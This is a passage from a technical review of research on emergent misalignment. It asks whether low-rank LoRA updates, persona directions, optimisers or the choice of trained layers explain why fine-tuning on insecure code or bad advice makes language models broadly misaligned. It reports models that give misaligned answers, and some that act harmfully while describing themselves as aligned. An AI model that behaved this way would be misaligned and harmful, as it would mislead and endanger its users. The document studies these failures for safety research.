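The two accounts make different predictions about spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics. In the invented example above, adding bad medical advice would rule out the programmer who is merely careless with code and leave the malicious character as the best explanation. The inference account therefore predicts more misalignment from varied data, while the accumulation account would predict less because each topic gets fewer examples.

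Nadaf tested this with about 230,000 tokens of bad data, either spread over four topics in one run or divided into single-topic runs. Training on the four topics together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than adding up four separately trained adapters did, and by 13.0 nats more than training on an equally varied mixture of harmless data. He takes this as support for inference.

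The support is fragile. Training on the harmless mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115 nats, compared with 128 for the bad mixture, so most of the increase is unrelated to bad character. Subtracting the change in the log-probability of aligned answers turns the bad mixture's advantage over the combined adapters into a deficit of 9.2 nats. When answers were sampled, the four-topic model gave misaligned ones 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single-topic models, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained on only code and financial advice gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time.

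A model that had adopted a new character should also describe itself as having that character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and reported being misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A deceitful character might also claim to be aligned, so the second pattern doesn't refute the inference account. But an account that can explain both patterns equally well doesn't predict which one will occur.

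Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to represent characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character, and varied more when they repeated the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the differences between prompted personas occupied fewer effective dimensions after harmful fine-tuning than before it or after harmless fine-tuning. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the view that the model's character changes coherently, because the models in its experiments kept their general capabilities after fine-tuning. Both could be true, since a model can keep those capabilities and still become worse at representing distinct characters.

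The inference account also has trouble explaining the timing. The models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained had learned most of the insecure-code skill before misalignment became detectable. If every insecure example is evidence about the speaker, it isn't obvious why a model's character would change so long after it learned the skill.

### Why would training use what is available?

Wang and colleagues still rely on the argument that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. In their version, pretraining supplies the persona, and strengthening it reduces the training loss but strengthens its other behaviours too. The persona's existence before fine-tuning doesn't by itself explain why training strengthens it instead of learning the narrow task separately.

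Slightly strengthening a direction the pretrained model already has may not be enough to cause broad misalignment. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic-persona latent was clearly more active in GPT-4o, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. So how far fine-tuning moves the model matters as well as the direction, and pretraining can't determine that distance in advance.

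Results from full fine-tuning are the clearest problem for the strong form of the view. In experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code misaligned Qwen2.5-32B under LoRA but hardly at all under full fine-tuning. Both methods started from identical weights, and so from the same pretrained personas, which therefore can't explain the difference. Bad medical advice, however, misaligned the same models under both methods. Whether training uses an existing persona thus depends on the combination of data and training method, and the limit on rank is one difference between the two methods.

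## Do the theorems apply to fine-tuning a pretrained model?

The low-rank theorems might apply to LoRA but not to full fine-tuning, even though both methods start from the same pretrained weights. LoRA trains a product of two matrices that starts at zero, much like the models in the theorems. Full fine-tuning trains the pretrained weights themselves, which start large and usually change only a little.

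### LoRA as matrix factorisation

In LoRA, B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so the two factors do not meet the balance condition that the earlier equation for the growth of singular values requires.

To see what this changes, consider one direction to which A contributes a number a and B contributes b. The update's singular value is σ = ab, and training should bring it to σ*. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at its starting value, a₀², which gives

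dσ/dt = √(a₀⁴ + 4σ²) (σ* − σ)

If a₀² is much smaller than σ, the square root is close to 2σ, and LoRA has the same bias as an ordinary product of two matrices. If a₀² is much larger, the square root is close to a₀², and the bias disappears. For example, if the targets are 4 and 1 and a₀² = 0.001, the smaller singular value is only about 0.003 when the larger one reaches 2. With a₀² = 10, it is already 0.49 at the same point. Below the limit r, LoRA is therefore biased towards low rank only if A starts small compared with the change training has to make.

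Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, analysed LoRA from a small initialisation in a model that is the product of two pretrained matrices, each with an adapter. They assume that this product fits its original target exactly, and that the new target differs from it by a rank-one matrix σuvᵀ, where u and v are already singular vectors of the pretrained product. While the adapters are still tiny, gradient flow first turns them towards these directions. The loss then falls exponentially to a level that depends on the scale of A's initial values. A smaller scale gives a lower final loss, and training time grows only logarithmically as the scale shrinks.

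The training time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the pretrained weights along the new direction. LoRA thus learns fastest where the model already has strong weights, which resembles the idea that fine-tuning draws on an existing persona. But the theorem assumes that the required change has rank one and lies along a pretrained direction. It also specifies every entry of the target, so only one product of the LoRA matrices fits. The theorem therefore can't explain why training would produce a broad solution rather than a narrow one that fits equally well.

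Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, allow a non-linear network. They assume that an update of rank at most r minimises the full fine-tuning loss, including any penalty from weight decay, and they limit how the loss curves near that update. If the maximum curvature is less than twice the minimum, every nearby point where LoRA can settle is a global minimum. Otherwise, LoRA may settle at a bad solution. That failure should be easy to notice because the bad solution uses all r directions and lies far from the best one.

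The curvature assumption becomes less plausible as the rank rises. When Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify sentiment, the estimated ratio of maximum to minimum curvature was about 8 at rank 8 and 321 at rank 32. At rank 64 the estimated minimum was negative, so the theorem no longer applied.

The assumption of a low-rank solution depends heavily on weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Applying it to the LoRA matrices A and B gives the same best solution as penalising the nuclear norm of their product BA. When Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa's full matrices without the nuclear-norm penalty, the highest rank of any update was 749. A penalty of 0.001 reduced this to 107 and one of 0.005 reduced it to 5, so the low rank here comes from an explicit penalty rather than an implicit bias of gradient descent.

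The theorems also give an upper limit on the approximate rank that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay can reach, but it is too loose to matter for the misalignment experiments. Drake and Eberstadt trained their LoRA adapters with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Combined with a weight decay of 0.1 and an approximation error of 10%, those settings give a limit of about 30 million, while the matrices in these models have a rank of several thousand at most.

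LoRA and full fine-tuning can also fit the data equally well and still reach very different solutions. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, solved an example in which the loss depends only on a matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. LoRA reaches zero loss at every rank. But full training from zero ends at a multiple of the identity matrix, while the directions of the LoRA solution come entirely from A's random starting values. For an n by n matrix, the expected squared distance between the two solutions, relative to the squared size of the full one, is

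(n² + n − 2) / (nr + 2)

With n = 100, this is 99 at rank one and still about 3 at rank 32.

In their other example, LoRA is trained to approximate a known matrix. It finds the best rank-r approximation, which keeps the r largest singular values. But the proof requires the factors to start aligned with that matrix's singular vectors, and ordinary LoRA does not initialize them that way.

### Full fine-tuning and the smallest change

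In the trace example, a rank-one matrix would have fitted as well as a full-rank one, but full training ended at a full-rank matrix because gradient descent minimised the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For example, if a two-by-two matrix must have a trace of 2, the identity matrix fits, with rank two and a norm of about 1.41. A matrix with 2 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere also fits and has rank one, but its norm is larger, at 2.

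Full fine-tuning has the same preference if the weights change so little that the model's outputs are nearly linear in the change:

f(W₀ + ΔW) ≈ f(W₀) + ⟨∇f(W₀), ΔW⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With squared error, plain gradient descent in this linear model approaches the smallest ΔW, in Frobenius norm, that fits the data. The rank of this ΔW depends on the gradients, because ΔW is a weighted sum of them.

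A neural network still multiplies its weight matrices together, which might seem to restore the bias towards low rank. But consider two pretrained matrices W₂ and W₁ that change by D₂ and D₁. Their product changes by

W₂D₁ + D₂W₁ + D₂D₁

The last term is negligible while the changes are small. The other two depend on the pretrained weights, so the speed of learning along a direction does not depend on how far the change has grown. In the theorems about small initial weights, the strongest direction pulls ahead of the others because the speed does depend on that growth.

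Full fine-tuning should still have a different bias, toward directions that are already strong in the pretrained model. By the earlier equation for two factors, a direction with a pretrained singular value of 9 changes 900 times as fast as one with a value of 0.01, if the error is the same. This bias fits the pretraining view, but it doesn't imply that the update has low rank.

It is unclear how well the linear approximation describes real fine-tuning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven instruct models with their base versions and found updates between 1 and 13% of the size of the weights. Models specialised for code and maths, which had much more training, had updates about as large as the weights. Even a relatively small update can have a large effect. When Altaf added a random update of the same size as the real one to Qwen3-0.6B,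 the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%.

Low-rank solutions can exist in the linear regime even if full fine-tuning isn't biased towards them. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, in this regime, LoRA can find solutions that generalise well with a rank of order √N for N training examples. For 6,000 examples, √N is about 77, but the result leaves out a constant factor.

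### Low rank from the gradient itself

A low-rank update can also arise without factorised weights or a small start, because narrow training data may produce similar gradients. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx. Token i contributes the matrix δᵢxᵢᵀ to the gradient, where xᵢ is the activation entering the layer and δᵢ is the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Let x̄ and δ̄ be the averages over N tokens. The average gradient is then

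G = δ̄x̄ᵀ + C, where C = (1/N) Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

The first term has rank one. The second, C, is the covariance between the errors and the activations, and it can have high rank. G is close to rank one if both averages are large compared with C. This can happen even when the individual tokens differ, because C is zero whenever their errors and activations are uncorrelated.

For example, let half the training tokens have activation (2, 1) and error (1, 0.5), and the other half have activation (2, −1) and error (1, −0.5). The averages are (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the common term has a singular value of 2, while the covariance has a singular value of 0.5. The common term accounts for 94% of the sum of the squared singular values.

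On a new prompt with activation x′, a step with learning rate η changes the layer's output by

−η [(x̄·x′) δ̄ + Cx′]

If the common term dominates, every prompt shifts along the same line, in proportion to how much its activation resembles the average training activation. This extends the earlier one-step example from a single training token to many.

This predicts a broad change in the activations, but not necessarily a malicious one. The average error reflects everything that would make the training answers more probable, including their format and topic, so training on secure code should also cause a common shift. The effect should weaken during training, because once the model has corrected the average error, more of what is left to learn lies in C.

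The same argument applies to LoRA. B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so only B changes at the first step. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the weights by −ηGA₀ᵀA₀, where A₀ is the random starting value of A. Averaged over random starts, A₀ᵀA₀ is a multiple of the identity, so the expected LoRA update points in the same direction as the full fine-tuning update. A low rank limit makes the first step noisier but not systematically broader. If the rank limit makes LoRA spread misalignment further than full fine-tuning does, it must do so later in training.

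### The rank of real updates

Altaf measured updates from full fine-tuning and compared them with random matrices of the same shape. One measure, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B after training on 10,000 instructions, with each rank measure as a share of its maximum.

| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random matrix |
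|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the sum of squares | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |
| Share of the sum of squares in the top direction | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The update has a few unusually strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which helps reconcile the earlier findings. Stable rank mostly reflects the strong directions, while the number of directions needed to reach 90%, which Biderman and colleagues counted, mostly reflects the tail. Even by stable rank, the update is far from a single direction.

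The same shape appeared in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the apparent rank may come from rounding, because released models usually store rounded weights. In two late training stages of OLMo 2, only 13% and 3% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

A concentrated update is also weak evidence that training has found a meaningful concept. Equal amounts of instructions, Wikipedia text and code produced similarly concentrated updates in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Wikipedia text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated update, with 9% of the sum of squares in one direction. The outer-product argument may explain this, because scrambled text leaves little to learn beyond word frequencies, which all the examples share. But Altaf found that the top directions of other updates also aligned with word frequency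 in late layers, so the result remains unexplained.

Some evidence supports the prediction that updates become less concentrated during training. When Altaf trained on code for about 2.7 times as many steps, the stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4% of its maximum. The longer run also used more text, which could itself have made the update more varied.

None of these runs produced emergent misalignment. The most relevant measurement of it comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then kept only the strongest directions of the update in each matrix. The misalignment rate rose steadily as they kept more directions, up to 256, where it was close to the full update's rate. Broad misalignment under full fine-tuning therefore didn't come from just one or two directions per matrix. This counts against a strict low-rank explanation, though 256 is a small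 part of the several thousand directions available, and the experiment used one training run.

The same truncation test was inconclusive for insecure code, because full fine-tuning on it caused almost no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how much of each update lay along their persona direction. For insecure code, the amount was 3.7 times chance level with LoRA, but only 1.4 times with full fine-tuning. The difference disappeared when they used a persona direction built from independent data, and no update exceeded 1.5 times chance level along that direction.

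LoRA and full fine-tuning also differ in how the update combines with the pretrained weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. LoRA often introduced singular vectors that had large singular values and were unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, these dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but not at rank 2,048, and full fine-tuning almost never produced them.

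One reason is that a low-rank update concentrates its size in fewer directions. An update of Frobenius norm F and rank r has a largest singular value of at least F/√r, which is F at rank one and F/8 at rank 64. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, used only the pretrained weights to derive how large this singular value must be in each layer before an intruder appears. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two on 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning spread its update over so many directions that the largest singular value stayed far below the threshold in every layer. LoRA did not always cross the threshold either. With rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral's layers and in none of OLMo-2's.

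Intruder dimensions don't necessarily contradict the idea that LoRA strengthens a persona the model already has, because a direction can be important in the residual stream without being a singular vector of any one matrix. For example, an equal mixture of 5,120 singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.014 with each of them, so it would look new when compared with them one at a time, even if later layers already used it.

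LoRA also doesn't generally disturb the model more widely than full fine-tuning does. After instruction training on code, Biderman and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on three unrelated reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA. Full fine-tuning did more damage to other abilities, so if low rank causes misalignment to spread after training on insecure code, it must favour that particular change.

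### Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. The gradient in the earlier example was

G = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]

Taking signs gives the identity matrix, so a nearly rank-one gradient becomes a step with two equally strong directions. But if we rotate the coordinates of both the inputs and the outputs by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes

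G = [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]]

All its signs are positive, so Adam's step now has rank one. Plain gradient descent would make the same change in both cases. Adam can therefore weaken or strengthen a tendency towards low rank, depending on which coordinates the model stores its features in.

Matrix factorisation has a similar ambiguity, because we can rotate the space between the two factors without changing their product. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that Adam, unlike the loss, depends on the choice of basis, so it may select a different solution from among those that fit. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that Adam generalised worse than stochastic gradient descent in deep matrix factorisation with noisy training labels. The two methods minimised different measures of how sharply the loss curves around the solution.

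Muon, a newer optimiser, changes the bias more predictably. It is designed to set every non-zero singular value of a step to one, so a direction that dominates the gradient gets no more weight than a weak one. In the example, Muon's step would be the identity matrix in both the original and the rotated coordinates. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) cites work that connects using Muon and weight decay together to training under a limit on the largest singular value, which doesn't penalise using more directions.

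In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested whether this affects generalisation. They built a small linear network with seven input sources and seven output domains, all connected through one shared layer. Each source encoded the same four numbers in its own way, and the correct answer for a number was always the same. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 source-domain pairs.

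Stochastic gradient descent found a shared solution of rank about four, which gave correct answers for the combinations missing from training. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training data just as well, but it memorised the training combinations separately, with a higher effective rank, and failed on the missing ones. This is the closest parallel to the low-rank explanation, because two solutions with the same training loss differ in both their rank and how broadly they generalise. If the same bias caused emergent misalignment, fine-tuning all the weights with Muon should make the misalignment less broad than fine-tuning them with plain gradient descent. However, the network learned its shared layer from scratch, whereas a language model already has many shared features before fine-tuning.

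A bias towards learning one pattern at a time also doesn't determine which pattern a model learns first. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits that each contained an extra pixel revealing the answer. Gradient descent relied more on the digit than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but Muon relied more on the digit when the pixel was brighter. By analogy, a bias towards the strongest pattern would produce broad misalignment only if malice were a stronger pattern in the training data than the coding flaws.

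### What carries over to language models

The factorisation theory applies most directly to LoRA, provided that the matrix A starts small enough and the optimiser behaves like gradient descent. Even then, the convergence theorems assume that a low-rank solution exists, and they don't establish whether that solution changes behaviour broadly or narrowly. For full fine-tuning, the idea that the model learns one rank at a time is only an analogy, because the pretrained weights are already large.

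The outer-product argument carries over better, since any layer that multiplies activations by weights has gradients of this form. It is a reason to expect narrow training to shift unrelated prompts in a common direction, at least early on and under plain gradient descent. But the argument applies to both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it can't explain why training on insecure code misaligns Qwen2.5-32B under LoRA but hardly at all under full fine-tuning. If rank causes this difference, changing the rank within LoRA should change how far the misalignment spreads.

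## Does changing the rank change how far behaviour spreads?

Two groups varied the adapter's rank when training models on insecure code. Cundy found the most misalignment at a middle rank, but Drake and Eberstadt found the most at rank one. A third group trained models on bad advice and found that rank hardly changed how much of the learned behaviour carried over to other topics.

### Two rank sweeps on insecure code

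Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds at each rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, so the larger adapters learned the task better, but the misalignment rate peaked at about 2% near rank 50.

Most of that peak came from two evaluation questions, one about the model's dearest wish and one about making money quickly. Most of the other questions drew little misalignment at any rank, and a few followed a different pattern. The highest ranks also differed from the rest in numerical precision, because above rank 192 Cundy had to store the model's weights at 4-bit precision to fit them in memory. Full fine-tuning didn't fit in memory either, so the sweep has no run without a limit on rank. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, and Cundy accepts that this shouldn't happen if the limit on rank is the only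 cause.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at four ranks, with the same learning rate and one seed per rank. They sampled 800 answers from each model to the eight standard questions.

| Rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

This fits the version of the persona theory in which a single direction is enough. But the pattern did not appear when Drake and Eberstadt repeated the sweep on the smaller 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, where the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

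A tight limit on rank is not enough to produce broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein kept the rank at 32 and varied the model. Of their 12 open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. Model family may also matter. Drake and Eberstadt found that Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code about 21% of the time, roughly double the comparison rate, but its misalignment rate was only 1.7%, against 0.5% for the comparison.

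Misalignment rates also vary with the random seed. Five rank-32 adapters that Drake and Eberstadt trained on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the same recipe had rates of 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. The 1.3% at rank 64 lies within this range, so a single run at each rank can't show that rank 64 differs from rank 32. The 10.4% at rank one is well above that range.

### Rank, learning rate and training loss

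Changing the rank usually also changes the factor by which LoRA scales the product BA. This factor is α/r in the original method and α/√r in the variant that Drake and Eberstadt used, where r is the rank and α is a constant the experimenter chooses. If α stays fixed, a higher rank gives a smaller factor.

Some comparisons change other settings along with rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes one set-up with a single rank-one adapter, α = 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and another with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices, α = 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Under the original scaling rule, α divided by rank, the scaling factor would be 256 in the first and 2 in the second. These settings may suit each set-up's purpose, but a difference in misalignment between the two would be weak evidence about the effect of rank.

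The six adapters that Drake and Eberstadt trained at two ranks and three learning rates show how much the learning rate matters.

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
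| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Drake and Eberstadt predicted that the rank-one adapter would be more misaligned at every learning rate. It was more misaligned at the two higher rates, but at the lowest rate it learned nothing and was less misaligned.

As the training loss decreases, the rates among prose answers rise to a peak at a loss of 0.179 and then fall. One could therefore describe all six results by how far training had gone, without mentioning rank. But every rank-64 adapter reached a lower loss than every rank-one adapter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of training progress.

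This rise and fall may also explain why the two sweeps disagree. At the lowest learning rate, misalignment increases between rank 1 and rank 64, as it does below Cundy's peak. At the higher learning rates it decreases, as it does above the peak. Both groups may have found the same curve, with the learning rate determining which rank produces the most misalignment. Testing this would require a full rank sweep at each of several learning rates.

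Whether a higher rank increases or reduces misalignment could also depend on the data. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on risky financial advice, misalignment mostly rose as the loss fell. If a higher rank lowers the loss on such data, it might increase misalignment, the opposite of what Drake and Eberstadt found for insecure code.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt also compared rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. Both methods used the same insecure code, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. Over four seeds and 3,200 answers per condition, the instruct model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%.

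In the instruct model, fine-tuning on insecure code with LoRA produced a misalignment rate 3.31 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on secure code, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 6.28. Under full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs originally used different software, hardware and learning rates. When Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA through the same script as full fine-tuning, the instruct model still gave misaligned answers 3.5% of the time, whether they used LoRA's usual learning rate or full fine-tuning's. In a single run on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, misaligned answers were also more frequent after LoRA (16 out of 400) than after full fine-tuning (one out of 160).

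Training loss doesn't explain the gap either. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning ended at a loss of 0.159 and the rank-64 adapter at 0.155, but the fully fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the adapter. Full fine-tuning also didn't produce misalignment that later disappeared, since the rate was at most 0.75% at all eight checkpoints that Drake and Eberstadt tested in the main run.

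The format of the answers accounts for more of the gap. After full fine-tuning, the model answered most of the questions with code, which the scoring doesn't count as misaligned. In the first three seeds, 11%, 10% and 24% of its answers were coherent prose. Of those prose answers, 1.2%, 6.3% and 3.2% were misaligned, compared with 6.1%, 6.8% and 7.4% after LoRA. Pooled across the seeds, the rates are about 3.4% for full fine-tuning and 6.8% for LoRA, a twofold difference. The same seeds show a tenfold difference when all answers are counted.

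Some evidence suggests that the code answers don't hide further misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt asked a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to reason before answering, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to about 90% in one prompt format. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. However, this was a single run on a different model, and there is no LoRA result with the same prompts to compare it with.

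Full fine-tuning may also have been less effective than LoRA at teaching the model to write insecure code. In the same three seeds, 26 to 28% of the model's coherent code was insecure after LoRA, compared with 17 to 23% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code gave 13.7%, so the insecure examples added only about six percentage points. This weaker learning may partly explain why broad misalignment was lower after full fine-tuning.

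### The same comparison with bad medical advice

The large gap between methods disappears when the training data are openly harmful. The table gives misaligned shares of all answers from one seed.

| Training data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full, base | Full, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |

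With bad medical advice, removing the limit on rank lowered the rate by only three percentage points in the instruct model and seven in the base model. These differences could be due to the seed or the learning rate.

### Penalising the size of the update

To test whether full fine-tuning avoids the persona on insecure code only because its update is so large, Drake and Eberstadt added this penalty to the training loss:

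λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty is λ times the squared norm of the whole update, θ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the current weights. One model was trained at each value of λ.

| λ | Misaligned share of all answers | Rate of insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 10⁻² | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

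The misalignment rate stayed near zero throughout. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the update's structure, including its rank, matters and that its size does not.

However, the weakest penalty had already removed most of the insecure code, and the stronger ones removed all of it. A model that hasn't learned the trained behaviour has little to spread to other topics, so these runs can't show what would happen if a small update did teach the behaviour. The experiment counts against one simple explanation based on size, but it isn't direct evidence for one based on rank because it never limited the rank.

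*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five ways of limiting misalignment during training, including penalties on changes to the model's output probabilities and to its internal features. Its standard was more demanding, because a method had to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn a narrow harmful behaviour. Mixing in ordinary examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them, gave the best results overall.

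### How much carries over from what a model has learned?

A raw misalignment rate combines how well a model learned the trained behaviour with how much of that behaviour carried over to other topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, separated the two. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the share of unsafe answers on the training topic, p_in, and on another topic, p_out. Across models trained in many different ways, the rates approximately followed

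Φ⁻¹(p_out) = intercept + slope × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is called the probit and converts a rate into a number on an unbounded scale. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The probit stretches both ends of the range of rates, so an increase from 95% to 99% is about as large on the probit scale as an increase from 50% to 75%.

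The probit of a rate of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite, so Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) for k unsafe answers out of n before taking the probit.

The next table shows what such lines imply, using an invented intercept of −0.5.

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Elsewhere, with slope 0.6 | Elsewhere, with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
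| 90% | 61% | 45% |
| 98% | 77% | 55% |

A change in training can reduce how far a behaviour spreads simply because the model learns less of it. It can also change how far the behaviour spreads for a given amount of learning. The constraint hypothesis requires this second effect, so a low-rank model should give more unsafe answers on other topics than a higher-rank model with the same rate of unsafe answers on the training topic.

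Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other kinds of advice, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² so that the models learned very different amounts. For each pair of topics, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation on the probit scale.

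For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on medical advice, they fitted separate lines for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at eight ranks from 1 to 256. They set α to twice the rank, which keeps the usual scaling factor constant. On each of the five other topics, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Varying the weight decay between 0 and 0.1 also changed the slope by at most 0.13. In the invented example, raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.73 would increase the rate elsewhere from 61% to 67% when the rate on the training topic is 90%.

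This is the best evidence against the idea that limiting rank makes fine-tuning generalise broadly, at least for openly harmful advice. It isn't conclusive, because two lines with the same slope can have different intercepts, and the behaviour would then spread more in the model with the higher line. The pooled lines fit well, which limits the size of such differences but doesn't rule out small ones.

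The relation also predicts some models poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's average, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, one of the least typical models, had a slope of 0.16 when it was trained on sports advice and asked medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

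An experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein seems to conflict with the finding that the learning rate only moves a model along its line. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the usual learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment but kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task. The probit scale could explain part of this, because a small loss of performance near 100% is a large change on that scale. They also trained on code and used different tests, so the line for GPT-4o may have a different shape.

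### Which layers are trained

Changing which layers are trained had a clearer effect than changing the rank. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers gave a lower slope than the first three for all ten pairs of topics, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope for the last three layers was also lower than the slope for the whole model on all ten pairs, with a median difference of 0.28.

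They also compared pairs of early-layer and late-layer models whose unsafe rates on the training topic were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 pairs, the median difference in unsafe rates on other topics was about 2 points. But when both models gave unsafe answers on the training topic at least half the time, the late-layer model's unsafe rate on other topics was lower by a median of 28 points. This matches the pattern in the invented table, where a shallower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

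Within one model, the first three and last three layers allow updates of the same rank, so a limit on rank can't explain why one set spreads the behaviour further. One possible reason is that a change in an early layer affects all later computation, while a change in the last layers affects only the final steps. Pepe and Tipirneni's single-layer adapters partly fit this idea, since the one in layer 51 of 64 caused almost no misalignment.

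Steering produces a different pattern. When Mukherjee and colleagues added a vector for unsafe advice to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, adding it at the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where steering best elicits a behaviour therefore does not reliably predict how widely training in that layer will spread it.

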